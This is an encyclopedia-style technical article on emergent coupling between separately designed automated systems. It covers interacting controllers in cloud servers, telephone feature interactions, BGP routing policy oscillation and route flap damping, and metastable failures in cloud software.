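# Emergent coupling between independently optimising autonomous systems

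## How separately designed systems come to affect one another

Emergent coupling occurs when one automated system affects another in a way that no designer specified, only because the two run in the same environment. Engineers design, test and approve each system separately. The link appears later, through a processor that both programs use, a price that both respond to or the voltage on a shared power line. When the influence runs both ways, each system's response disturbs the other, and systems that work well on their own can swing back and forth, stall or run to an extreme together. Researchers have studied these effects in internet routing, cloud computing, mobile networks, electricity grids, securities markets and retail pricing, and more recently among AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly plan, act through software tools and observe the results.

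Two systems are coupled when the actions of one change what the other observes or can do. Engineers create coupling on purpose whenever they make one program call another. The term "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems. *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) uses it for behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of the components.

### Controllers, gain and feedback

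Many of these systems are controllers, which repeatedly measure something, compare the measurement with a goal and act to close the gap. A thermostat does this with room temperature. *No "Power" Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008), a study of power management in data centres, describes a controller that adjusts a processor's speed to keep it, for example, 75% busy. If light demand leaves the processor only 10% busy, the controller steps the clock speed down, so that the same work takes up more of the processor's capacity and the machine draws less power.

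A controller's action changes the quantity it measures next. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's action comes back to it as a changed input. The control textbook that Caltech hosts online defines feedback more broadly, as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. This definition also covers connections that no engineer made.

Feedback is negative when the loop counteracts a change and positive when the loop adds to it. Negative feedback lets a thermostat settle, but a system with negative feedback can still fail to settle if its gain is too high. Gain is the size of a system's response relative to the change that caused it. If a climate system raises the temperature by three degrees when it is one degree too low, it will overshoot by two degrees, then by four in the other direction. Engineers call this repeated swinging oscillation.

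Most controllers are also adaptive systems, meaning that they change their actions or their rules in response to what they observe while running. A thermostat changes only its actions, while a pricing program that learns from past sales also changes its rule, so the rule it uses now is different from the one tested last month.

Systems are separately authorised when different owners approved them, or when one owner approved them in separate decisions without reviewing them together. A system's behaviour is locally rational when it is sensible given the system's own goal and the information it has. An investigator looking for a broken part in a group of locally rational systems may find none. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* explains what this means for safety approval.

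That 2026 paper argues that when many agents work across a large area, they can deadlock (each waits forever for another) or livelock (all keep acting but none makes progress), even if each agent has been proved safe on its own.

### Dependencies that no diagram shows

Engineers usually record how one system relies on another. A design-time dependency is written down or visible before the systems run, for example as a call in the code or a clause in a contract. In a typical example from *Dark matter force* (Richardson, 2025), an online shop's order service sends a credit request to its customer service before it confirms an order, so orders fail when the customer service is down. Richardson calls this "runtime coupling" because the harm appears while the program runs, but it is still a design-time dependency because the call is visible in the code.

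A runtime dependency in the stricter sense exists only while the systems run, through shared resources, signals, prices or physical quantities. Suppose a company has a payroll program and a booking site for customers. Different teams own them, they exchange no data, and no architecture diagram connects them, but both use processor time from the same pool of machines. The payroll program starts more worker processes when it falls behind schedule, and the booking site starts more copies of itself when it slows down. At the end of the month, payroll's worker processes take up processor time and the site slows. The site then starts extra copies, which take processor time away from payroll, so payroll starts still more worker processes. Each program does what its owners approved, but together they form a feedback loop through the shared pool.

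A declaration that systems are separate is weak evidence that they are. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes a design for the software that runs AI agents, in which agents get different sets of tools partly to stop them from interfering with one another. It also warns that the agents can still compete for compute pools, locks (which let one program at a time use a record), outside services and schedulers, and that engineers have to measure these hidden couplings separately. Its formula for this interference has one term for overlapping tools and another for the hidden couplings, but the formula is still an untested hypothesis.

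Even when one team designs a single machine, its design models can miss ways in which the parts affect one another. *A Conceptual Framework for Refining Influence Knowledge from Simulation Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose mission time depends on both its set speed and how well it perceives and tracks its target. The initial design models do not represent those relationships explicitly, and the paper proposes recovering them from simulations.

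### What carries the influence

The simplest way for separately designed systems to affect one another is through a shared resource. Processor time, memory, network capacity and radio spectrum are all finite, so one system cannot use what another has taken.

Systems can also affect one another through a shared signal or price, without sending each other anything. Each system reads the same number, and its actions change that number. For example, a program that sells shares lowers the price that every other trading program reads next.

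Systems can also affect one another through a physical quantity that they share. Two solar installations on the same street both measure the voltage of the line, and each alters it by feeding in power. This couples them even though no data link joins them.

One system affects another most directly by changing its state, as when a program edits or deletes a file that another relies on. *AgentFlow* (2026), a tool that analyses the code of AI agent programs before they run, separates explicit links, such as messages and handoffs, from implicit ones, in which one agent writes to a shared object and another reads it. It represents an implicit link as a path from the writer through the object to the reader. This works because the shared object appears in the code, which is usually not true of a processor pool that the operating system divides up.

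Specialists in critical infrastructure use a classification that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly published in 2001. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, describe its four classes: physical links, which transfer goods such as power or water; cyber links, which transfer data; geographic links, between facilities in the same place; and logical links, which cover everything else. Links through prices belong to the logical class. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that analysts had made this class a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely included it in their assessments. They attributed logical links to human decisions. Software that sets prices creates the same kind of link, but a faster one, in the class that analysts have developed least.

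### A load balancer and a power optimiser

Bryan Ford's *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) illustrates the whole mechanism with a small example. Company A runs an application on two virtual servers leased from company B. A's load balancer divides incoming requests between the servers. Every minute, it measures how quickly each server responded during the past minute and sends more of the next minute's traffic to the less loaded one.

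Without A's knowledge, Company B runs its own controller to save electricity. Every minute, the controller measures how busy each processor core was, then lowers the voltage and speed of underused cores and raises them for overused ones.

Each controller is stable under an assumption its engineers had reason to make. A's controller is stable if the servers behave consistently, as dedicated machines would, and B's is stable if the load holds steady or varies independently of what B does. Starting either controller makes the other's assumption false.

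Suppose server 1 is slightly busier than server 2. A's load balancer moves some traffic away from server 1, and B's optimiser speeds server 1 up. Either action alone would bring the servers closer to balance, but together they overcompensate. A minute later, server 1 has less work and a faster processor, so it is now the less busy server, and the gap is wider than before. Both controllers then reverse, acting more strongly because of the wider gap. In Ford's account, all the traffic soon swings from one server to the other, which halves the system's capacity because one server is always nearly idle.

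A simplified calculation shows how the two corrections add up. It is an illustration and does not come from Ford's paper. Let x be the imbalance, the amount by which server 1 is busier than server 2. If A's controller removes a times x each minute, the imbalance one minute later is

x − ax = (1 − a)x.

If B's controller removes b times x on the strength of the same measurement, the imbalance becomes

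(1 − a − b)x.

If a = b = 1.2, each controller overcorrects a little. Either one alone multiplies the imbalance by −0.2 each minute, which shrinks it to a fifth and reverses its sign. Together they multiply it by −1.4, which also reverses the sign but enlarges the imbalance by 40%. A minus sign in the table means server 2 has become the busier server.

| Minute | One controller | Both controllers |
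|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | −1% | −7% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 3 | −0.04% | −13.7% |
| 4 | 0.008% | 19.2% |
| 5 | −0.002% | −26.9% |

An imbalance of 5% grows to about 27% in five minutes. The growth must stop once all the traffic is on one server.

The imbalance dies away when the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. A single controller is therefore safe with any gain between 0 and 2, but a pair is safe only when the *sum* of the gains lies in that range. Each team of engineers knows only its own controller's gain, a or b, so neither can check the sum.

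With a = b = 1, either controller alone would remove the whole imbalance in one minute, but together they make it swing forever at constant size. With a = b = 0.5 the coupling helps, since either controller alone would only halve the imbalance and the two together remove it. Timing matters as much as gain. If B's controller took its measurement only after A's correction had taken effect, the two multipliers of −0.2 would apply in turn, leaving 4% of the imbalance. The problem arises only when both controllers respond to the same stale reading. Ford made this likely by giving both a one-minute period, because the two cycles will eventually line up if their clocks run at slightly different rates.

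In the calculation, both controllers push against the imbalance at every step, so the feedback is negative and the fault is excessive gain, although Ford described the danger as a positive feedback loop. Separately designed controllers can also produce true positive feedback, and Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, gives an example with a web server. One policy saves energy by slowing the processor when load is low. Another protects users by admitting fewer requests when delays grow. On a lightly loaded server, the energy policy slows the processor, delays grow, the admission policy turns requests away, and the load falls further. Abdelzaher detects such loops by marking each causal link with a plus or minus and multiplying the signs around the loop. Each policy's own loop contains one minus and corrects itself, but the loop that runs through both policies contains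 two, which multiply to a plus, so throughput keeps falling.

### How far the evidence goes

Ford called the example "perhaps contrived", allowed that developers might catch it in testing, and presented the whole paper as speculation about risks that might never matter. By then, Raghavendra and colleagues had produced some firmer evidence by simulating five kinds of commercially available power controller together, using activity records from 180 servers at nine organisations. Without coordination, the controllers reduced performance by 12% in the main configuration, compared with 3% for a coordinated version, and exceeded their power limits somewhat more often (7% against 5%).

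Those differences are modest, which the researchers attribute partly to the low average load in their records. So they also ran two of the controllers on a real server in their laboratory. One set the processor's speed to match demand, and the other lowered that speed whenever the server drew too much power, but the first could overwrite the second's changes. The server overheated under sustained heavy load. This conflict is more direct than Ford's because both controllers changed the same setting, but it occurred with only two products on one machine.

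Heo, Henriksson and colleagues raised the general problem of incompatible adaptation policies in *Integrating Adaptive Components* (2007), using a group of servers as their case. Abdelzaher, who worked on that paper, later reported that two energy-saving policies for such a group, one slowing processors and the other switching machines off, could increase energy consumption when combined.

### Why ordinary control theory is not enough

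Engineers have long known how to analyse several feedback loops at once. The calculation above is a small example, and anyone who knew both gains could have predicted the result. But Ford pointed out that most of these methods assume some "master system architect" can control, or at least describe, every loop that might interact. That assumption fails in cloud computing because different companies develop the controllers, and each keeps its allocation methods as a business secret. Ford cited internet routing as a precedent, where the policies of separate networks can keep routes changing indefinitely.

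The work of Raghavendra and colleagues both supports and qualifies this. They connected one controller's output to another's target rather than using a central program with complete knowledge, which they dismissed as impractical when several vendors are involved. Instead of setting the processor's speed directly, the power limiter raised the efficiency controller's utilisation target, and the efficiency controller then slowed the processor. This required few changes, but every vendor had to open a setting or a measurement to the others, and somebody had to decide how to connect them. An operator can insist on that inside its own data centre, but the customer and cloud provider in Ford's example do not know that they have controllers to connect.

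### Cascades, correlated behaviour and collusion

Several other kinds of joint failure can look like feedback loops from outside. One is a cascade, in which a failure passes from one system to the next. In *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) describe a cascade in Rome in 2004, when a broken pipe flooded a telecommunications centre. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in, banks and post offices suffered delays, and the electricity distributor lost its remote monitoring. In a feedback loop, the effects would also have returned to the source, but nothing that happened at the check-in desks made the flood worse. Lewis and Petit make the corresponding distinction between a dependency, which runs one way, and an interdependency, which consists of two dependencies in opposite directions.

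Correlated behaviour means that many systems act alike because they share a design or a signal, whether or not they affect one another. In another example from Ford, an application keeps copies of its data with two storage companies so that it can survive the loss of either. Both companies rent their connections from the same network provider, so when that provider fails, the application loses both copies at once, even though neither storage company affected the other. One way to distinguish a loop from pure correlation is to keep one system's behaviour fixed and see whether the other's changes, as it would in a loop.

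Correlation can make coupling worse, though. Ten identical controllers, each with a gain of 0.3, respond gently on their own. If all ten respond to the same reading of the same imbalance, their gains sum to 3 and, by the same arithmetic as in the two-server example, the imbalance doubles every minute.

Collusion is intentional coordination at someone else's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats it as a separate failure mode from miscoordination and conflict, and lists destabilising dynamics as a risk factor. Emergent coupling requires neither a common plan nor awareness that the other system exists. It is harder to distinguish from collusion when pricing programs learn from one another's prices.

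### Telephone features

The problem is older than cloud computing. Telephone companies began to use computer-controlled switches in the 1960s, which let them offer features such as call forwarding, call waiting and voice mail. Customers could combine these features as they liked, though different people may have built them and introduced them years apart. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in producing the system's overall behaviour.

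One of Zave's examples is a loop between two copies of the same feature. An office telephone system has a feature named Call ASAP, which connects two people as soon as both their phones are free. If an attempt fails, the feature sets a timer and tries again shortly afterwards. It works correctly when only one of the two people uses it. But suppose that while Alice is on the phone, she and Bob each activate Call ASAP to reach the other. When both phones become free, the two copies of the feature act at about the same moment. Each needs both phones and neither gets both, so both attempts fail. Both timers then run out at about the same time, and the attempts collide again. This livelock can continue indefinitely, with both phones idle between tries.

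Interactions between telephone features were common. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight ordinary features at Bellcore, a research company that served the American telephone companies. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had specified interactions. Some pairs interacted in more than one way, so there were 37 interactions in all. When features clashed over an ambiguous signal, the network's software usually switched one of them off.

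That remedy requires software with authority over both features, which Ford's two companies lack. Telephony was losing some of that authority too, and Zave expected decentralisation and deregulation to create many new occasions for interaction. Zave also objected that most of the research assumed all interactions were bad. Some are useful, such as the one between the two controllers with gains of 0.5, so a rule forbidding all interaction would remove benefits as well as faults.

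### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow drew on industrial disasters to argue that systems with two properties will eventually have a major accident however hard people work to prevent it. The first property is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators cannot foresee. The second is tight coupling, which Perrow uses to mean a lack of slack: processes cannot wait, their order cannot change, and a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it.

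A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and full of unexpected interactions. A dam is also tightly coupled, but its workings are simple enough to follow, while a university has many unexpected interactions, but a substitute can take over a class and a dean can reverse a decision. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow recounts how four failures coincided at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators would have handled any one of them easily, and three had happened before. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, and over half of the reactor's core melted.

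The operators' role in this is close to local rationality, and Perrow's list of what makes a system complex includes feedback loops and "multiple and interacting controls". However, his theory starts from parts that fail, whereas every part works in Ford's example. Perrow also held that safety precautions can add complexity and so create new kinds of accident. A controller installed to protect a system is one more controller that can interact with others.

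Perrow also cautioned that the theory suits single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to the systems around them. The year 2000 date change gave some evidence for that caution. After extensive repairs and testing, many computers still failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

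Perrow saw no clear way to control systems that have both tight coupling and complex interactions, short of costly redesign. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to consult and only those at the top of an organisation have a view of the whole. But complex interactions require local control, since only the people closest to the process can make sense of small, odd failures. Perrow was describing organisations with someone at the top, whereas company A and company B have no common management.

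## Internet routing policies that never settle

The internet has no common management. It consists of networks called autonomous systems, each run by an internet provider, university, company or other organisation. Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues (2023) put their number at about 75,000 in *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies*. Each operator decides which routes its traffic takes, and most keep their rules for choosing them secret. Different networks' rules can conflict in a way that keeps routes changing forever, even though every router does what its owner intended.

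### How networks choose routes

Networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network that holds a block of addresses, known as a prefix, announces it to its neighbours. A neighbour that uses the route may add its own number to the announcement and pass it on, so every announcement carries a list of the networks that traffic would cross. When a route stops working, the network that announced it withdraws it, and every network that relied on it has to choose another.

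A router with several routes to the same prefix compares them first by local preference, a number that the network's operator assigns, and uses route length only to break ties. An operator can therefore favour a longer route, perhaps because it is cheaper. Routes would always settle if every network took the shortest path, so conflicts are possible only because operators can prefer other routes.

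### Three networks in a circle

The standard example of such a conflict is BAD GADGET. Networks 1, 2 and 3 form a circle around a destination, network 0. Each has a direct link to the destination and a link to its clockwise neighbour. Each prefers the route through that neighbour to its direct link, and accepts no other routes.

| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
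| 2 | 2 → 3 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| 3 | 3 → 1 → 0 | 3 → 0 |

Network 1 can use its preferred route, through network 2, only while network 2 uses its direct route, because otherwise the path would be too long. The same is true for each network around the circle. In a settled state, therefore, each network routes through its neighbour exactly when that neighbour uses its direct route.

No combination of routes meets this condition. If network 1 goes direct, network 3 goes through network 1, so network 2 cannot go through network 3 and has to go direct. But then network 1 prefers to go through network 2. If network 1 instead goes through network 2, network 2 must be going direct, which it would do only if network 3 were going through network 1. That requires network 1 to go direct, and it does not. Meeting the condition would require neighbours to make opposite choices, which is impossible in a circle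 of three but possible in a circle of four.

The next table follows the networks as they update one at a time.

| Step | Change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All start with direct routes | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | 1 moves to its first choice | via 2 | direct | direct |
| 2 | 2 moves to its first choice, which breaks 1's route | via 2 (broken) | via 3 | direct |
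| 3 | 1 goes back to its direct route | direct | via 3 | direct |
| 4 | 3 moves to its first choice, which breaks 2's route | direct | via 3 (broken) | via 1 |
| 5 | 2 goes back to its direct route | direct | direct | via 1 |
| 6 | 1 moves to its first choice, which breaks 3's route | via 2 | direct | via 1 (broken) |
| 7 | 3 goes back to its direct route | via 2 | direct | direct |

Step 7 leaves the networks where they were after step 1, so the cycle repeats. Every change is locally rational, since each network takes the best route available to it at that moment. This fault is harder to fix than the one in Ford's cloud example, where the two controllers had a balance point and would have reached it with lower gains. BAD GADGET has no balance point, so slower or gentler updates only spread the changes out over time.

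### Stable paths and dispute wheels

*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) gives a general account of when routing policies can fail to settle, and includes a version of BAD GADGET with a fourth network. The stable paths problem consists of a set of linked networks, one of which is the destination. Every other network ranks its permitted paths to the destination. A solution gives each network a path, or no path if none is open to it, such that no network could do better by extending a path that one of its neighbours is using. This is an equilibrium in which each network does as well as it can given what the others do, but it need not be the best arrangement for all of them together.

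BAD GADGET has no solution. Other cases have several but may still fail to reach one. In DISAGREE, two networks each prefer to reach the destination through the other. If one goes direct and the other goes through it, neither has a better route available, so there are two solutions. Whether the networks reach one depends on timing, as with Ford's controllers. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) shows that if both start with direct routes and always update at the same moment, they both switch to the indirect route, find it gone and switch back, over and over.

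Conflicting policies can also settle until a link fails. In BAD BACKUP, the fourth network has a direct link to the destination and prefers it to every other route, and all the routes settle. If that link fails, the system becomes BAD GADGET, and the routes never settle. Operators would have had no warning, because the network had run smoothly until then.

Griffin and colleagues trace these troubles to a pattern that they call a dispute wheel. It consists of networks u₀, u₁, …, uₖ₋₁ arranged around a rim. Each network uᵢ has

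- a spoke Qᵢ, which is a permitted path from uᵢ to the destination, and
- a rim path Rᵢ, which leads from uᵢ to the next network, uᵢ₊₁.

The networks form a dispute wheel if every uᵢ also permits the path that follows Rᵢ to the next network and then takes that network's spoke, and ranks it at least as high as its own spoke:

rank(Qᵢ) ≤ rank(RᵢQᵢ₊₁).

The numbering wraps around, so u₀ follows the last network. In BAD GADGET, the spokes are the three direct links and the rim paths are the links between neighbours.

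Griffin and colleagues prove that a set of policies with no dispute wheel has exactly one solution, and that a simplified version of BGP always reaches it, whatever order the messages arrive in. This remains true no matter which links fail, because removing links cannot create a wheel.

Part of the proof builds a solution outwards from the destination. At each stage, some networks already have fixed routes, and the procedure fixes the route of another network whose best remaining option leads directly to one of them. It gets stuck only if every network that could connect directly prefers a path through another network whose route is not yet fixed. That second network also prefers a path through a network without a fixed route, and so on. There are finitely many networks, so the chain must return to one it has already visited, and the resulting loop is a dispute wheel.

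A wheel is a warning sign but does not prove that there is trouble. BAD BACKUP contains one, yet has a single solution while all its links work. Ford thought the wheel model might extend to control loops in the cloud, but expected most of the remedies to be specific to routing.

### Why checking every policy is impractical

Many operators will not reveal their routing policies, which makes it hard to collect them all in one registry and search for conflicts. Even with a complete registry, the search would be computationally hard. Griffin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable solution exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to verify, but no known method quickly settles every large case.

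The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three statements to hold. Each variable becomes a DISAGREE pair, whose two solutions stand for true and false. Each clause becomes a network attached to a copy of BAD GADGET, which can settle only if the clause is satisfied. The whole network therefore has a stable solution exactly when such an assignment exists, so a fast test for stability would also quickly solve a puzzle known to be NP-complete.

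Routes may never settle even when a solution exists, as in DISAGREE, so an operator would want to know whether they could ever oscillate. Griffin and colleagues left open how hard that question is to answer. Fabrikant and Papadimitriou proved in *The complexity of game dynamics* (2008) that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than any NP-complete problem.

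These results concern the worst case, and a particular set of policies may be easy to check. But a check that finds no problem applies only to the policies and links in place at the time.

### The Gao-Rexford conditions

Gao and Rexford took a different approach, restricting the policies so that nobody has to check them together. They started from the contracts between networks. A customer pays its provider for access to the rest of the internet. Two peers carry traffic between their own customers without charging each other. The conditions follow from these relations:

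- A network passes routes learned from its customers to everyone, but passes routes learned from peers and providers only to its customers.
- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or a provider.
- No network is, directly or through a chain of others, its own provider.

If all networks meet these conditions, the routes always settle, and they settle again after links or networks fail. The proof follows the order in which choices become final. A network that has customer routes will use one of them, so its choice depends only on its customers, whose choices depend only on their own customers. Since the chain of customers cannot loop back, these choices become final from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. The remaining networks have to use routes from peers or providers. Peers offer them only customer routes, which are already final, and providers' choices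 become final from the top downwards.

BAD GADGET cannot arise under these conditions. If network 0 is a customer of all three networks around it, network 1 may prefer the route through network 2 only if network 2 is also a customer of network 1. By the same rule, network 3 must be a customer of network 2, and network 1 must be a customer of network 3. Network 1 would then be its own indirect provider, which the third condition forbids.

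An operator can follow the rules for preferring routes and passing them on without knowing anyone else's policy. In Gao and Rexford's example, the operator gives customer routes local preferences from 86 to 100 and all other routes 75 to 85, and can choose any order within each range. It also has a financial reason to prefer customer routes, since it does not pay its customers to carry traffic.

However, an operator cannot verify the ban on circular providers from its own contracts. Gao and Rexford relied on the market to prevent such circles, since a national network is unlikely to buy access from a metropolitan one. They also proposed a registry that would record only who is whose customer, provider or peer. A computer can quickly search such a registry for circles, even for the whole internet, without any operator having to disclose its routing policy.

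The guarantee also depends on how routers compare routes. A neighbour connected by several links can attach a number to its routes to indicate its preferred link for traffic. Some routers compare these numbers only between routes from the same neighbour. A router's ranking can then become circular, with route A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which can cause oscillation even when the commercial conditions hold. Gao and Rexford assumed that routers compare the numbers across all routes, and knew of no general solution for routers that do not.

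They suggested that ordinary commercial practice might explain why the internet had not yet suffered such oscillations. Researchers had shown in theory by 2002 that the danger existed, but they had not confirmed it by measurement, and Griffin and colleagues did not know whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability observed.

### How far real networks comply

Operators keep their policies private, so researchers have to infer compliance. In 2003, Wang and Gao examined 62 networks and found that local preferences mostly followed the expected order. In seven of them, at least 10% of neighbours did not fit that order, though some of these mismatches may have come from wrong guesses about who was whose customer.

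Kastanakis and colleagues repeated the study 20 years later using public servers that display networks' routing tables. Local preferences varied more than before, and some networks gave the same value to neighbours of different commercial types. The researchers concluded that the choice of path now depended less on commercial relations. Links between peers had also grown from 13% of known links in 1998 to 69% in 2023, largely because big content companies had built their own networks and connected them directly to many others. The true share is probably higher, since most of the links missing from such data are peer links.

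The guarantee can still hold when networks treat customers and peers equally. Gao and Rexford offered a looser rule that allows this, provided that peering also respects the hierarchy. That condition fails if, for example, a chain of peers connects a network to its own provider. In their counterexample of six networks, including the destination, one network treats its peers and customers equally, and three keep changing routes forever. Such chains become more likely as peer links multiply, so the looser rule probably offers less protection now than it did in 2001.

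In *R&E Routing Policy* (2025), Luckie, Wallace and colleagues studied networks that could reach destinations through either a research and education network or a commercial one. Only about 8–9% appeared to give both kinds of route the same local preference, so most operators in this sector still rank routes by type, although the study did not test the rule about customers. In 2024, Kirci, Torsiello and Vanbever compared methods of inferring policies on artificial networks whose policies were known. They found that the main weakness of Gao-Rexford models is a lack of detail more than of data, and improved the models by representing the individual routers inside each network. Some apparent violations may therefore come from treating a large network as a single point with a single policy.

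Even a real violation need not cause oscillation, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for stability. The measurements show that the guarantee covers only part of the internet, but not how close the rest is to instability.

### Route flap damping

A route can also keep changing because equipment is faulty. In the early 1990s, many circuits at the edge of the internet ran over analogue copper lines that kept failing and recovering. Each change, or flap, sent announcements across the internet, and routers of the time had little processing power to spare. According to The ISP Column (2007), engineers presented a remedy called route flap damping to the BGP working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force in October 1993. The standard that followed, *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), was meant to reduce the load on routers and prevent sustained oscillation without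 slowing recovery for routes that were generally stable.

A router that uses damping keeps a penalty score for each prefix from each neighbour. Every change raises the score, which otherwise decays exponentially. By default, routers from Cisco, a large manufacturer, add 1,000 for a withdrawal and 500 for a change of path, and halve the score every 15 minutes. When the score passes 2,000, the router stops using the route. It uses the route again when the score falls to 750, or after an hour at most. A route with a score of 3,000 therefore stays out of use for 30 minutes if it doesn't change again.

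The rule treats a route that changes often as unreliable. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that this can be wrong because of BGP's normal behaviour. When a destination disappears, routers switch to alternative routes they had learned earlier, announcing each one before finding that it doesn't work either. Engineers call this path exploration.

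In the paper's main example, five networks are all linked to one another, and a sixth, X, is linked only to network 5. Network 1 withdraws its route to a destination once and later restores it. After the withdrawal, network 5 switches through eight dead routes before giving up. A timer makes it wait 30 seconds between announcements, so it announces only three of the eight to X and then sends a withdrawal.

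| Message from network 5 to X | Penalty added | Total, ignoring decay |
|---|---|---|
| New route through 2 and 1 | 500 | 500 |
| New route through 2, 3 and 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| New route through 3, 4, 2 and 1 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Withdrawal | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The messages arrive within a couple of minutes, so the score has little time to decay and passes 2,000. When network 1 restores the route, X refuses to use it. X has no other way to reach the destination, so it stays cut off for at least 15 minutes after a single failure that may have been much shorter. With the settings that RIPE, a forum of European network operators, recommended at the time, suppression could last up to an hour. Mao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a laboratory with four networks, on both Cisco and Juniper routers.

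Some operators had already encountered the problem. In the mailing-list discussion *Route Flap Damping*, a contributor reported severe cases from July 2002 and noted that RIPE's recommendations had described the effect, though less clearly, since early 1998.

Dampers also interfere with one another. In 2005, Pei, Massey and Zhang found in simulations that false suppression of the kind Mao's team described accounted for only 30% of the delay after a single flap. They traced further delay to routers suppressing and releasing the route at different times. When one router releases a route, it sends new announcements, which other routers add to their own scores as further changes. Damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently. The mechanism meant to protect the network also coupled its routers in a new way, as Perrow's account of safety devices would suggest.

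Damping could not resolve a conflict between policies. Griffin and colleagues objected that it would only make the oscillation run in "slow motion". It would also hide the cause, since routers cannot distinguish flapping caused by a policy conflict from flapping caused by a bad cable.

### Revised settings and old defaults

In 2006 RIPE advised operators to turn off route flap damping, and by 2011 most had done so. For *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*, Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues modified a Cisco router to calculate damping penalties without suppressing any routes, and fed it live announcements for a week in 2010. They found that 3% of prefixes caused 36% of the messages. These prefixes accumulated very high penalties, while ordinary path exploration usually produced low ones, so a higher threshold could separate the two.

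Pelsser, Bush and colleagues turned these measurements into a standard, *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (2014). The figures below are estimates of the effect different thresholds would have had during that week.

| Suppression threshold | Prefixes suppressed | Reduction in update messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cisco default) | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

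A threshold of 6,000 would have spared nine in ten of the prefixes that the default suppressed, while keeping about two-fifths of the reduction in messages. RIPE endorsed damping with higher thresholds in 2013, and the 2014 standard recommends at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. The estimates of spared prefixes and message reduction come from a single router and do not capture the interaction between dampers that Pei and colleagues found.

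The standard also told manufacturers to leave their default settings unchanged, to avoid breaking configurations already in use, so an operator who switches damping on and changes nothing else still gets the old threshold. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020), in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, measured how common this is by making test prefixes flap on a schedule and working out which networks stopped passing them on. At least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, most of them with the outdated defaults. The true share may be higher, since the method could not detect networks that damp only their own customers. In March 2026, someone on a network operators' mailing list asked for evidence of how many networks still use damping with the old settings. Randy Bush (2026), who had worked on both the 2014 standard and the 2020 study,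 cited the study in reply.

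## Cloud systems whose repairs destabilise each other

Route flap damping cut off working routes because routers treated a burst of messages as evidence of a bad route. Software in cloud data centres can similarly mistake slowness for failure. A program that gets no answer sends its request again, and a manager program that stops receiving signals from a server replaces it. Both responses make sense if something has broken, but if the system is overloaded, the repeated requests add to the load and removing the server leaves less capacity to handle it.

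The result can be a metastable failure, in which a system stays in a bad state after the temporary shock that put it there has ended. Bronson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and researchers at first described such failures mainly by their symptoms, long delays and little useful output. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to combinations of components that would each recover from a shock alone, but whose attempts to recover keep disturbing one another.

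### Metastable faults and failures

The main example consists of a server, which answers requests, and a "retrier", which stands for all the server's clients together. The retrier forwards new requests, keeps a list of those still pending and resends any that have waited too long.

The theory starts with a measure of how far a component is from a good state. This measure, the potential function, is zero in good states and positive in all others, and the component's own actions never raise it. In symbols, a potential function f gives every state x a number f(x) ≥ 0 such that

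f(x) = 0 exactly when x is a good state, and

f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever the component's own action takes it from x to x′.

The potential of a server that can handle 35 requests per time step is its overload, max(0, Q − 35), where Q is the number of requests in its queue. The retrier's potential is the number of pending requests above a cutoff that allows for the newest ones.

A stabilising system is a component that reaches a good state and stays there as long as its environment behaves well enough. The environment is everything outside the component that can change its state. In symbols, some condition E on the environment satisfies

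E ⇝⁺ f = 0.

The arrow means that if the left side keeps holding, the right side eventually holds too, for as long as the left does. The server is stabilising because it clears any backlog if fewer than 35 requests and retries arrive per step. The retrier is stabilising because its list shrinks if answers to pending requests come in faster than new requests.

Components are compatible if each can settle once the components that affect it have settled. If Wⱼ is the set of components that change something component j reads, then some condition E on the outside environment must satisfy, for every j,

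E ∧ (fᵢ = 0 for every i in Wⱼ) ⇝⁺ fⱼ = 0.

This excludes combinations that could never have worked. The server and the retrier pass the test because a pause in new requests would let the server empty its queue and answer everything on the retrier's list.

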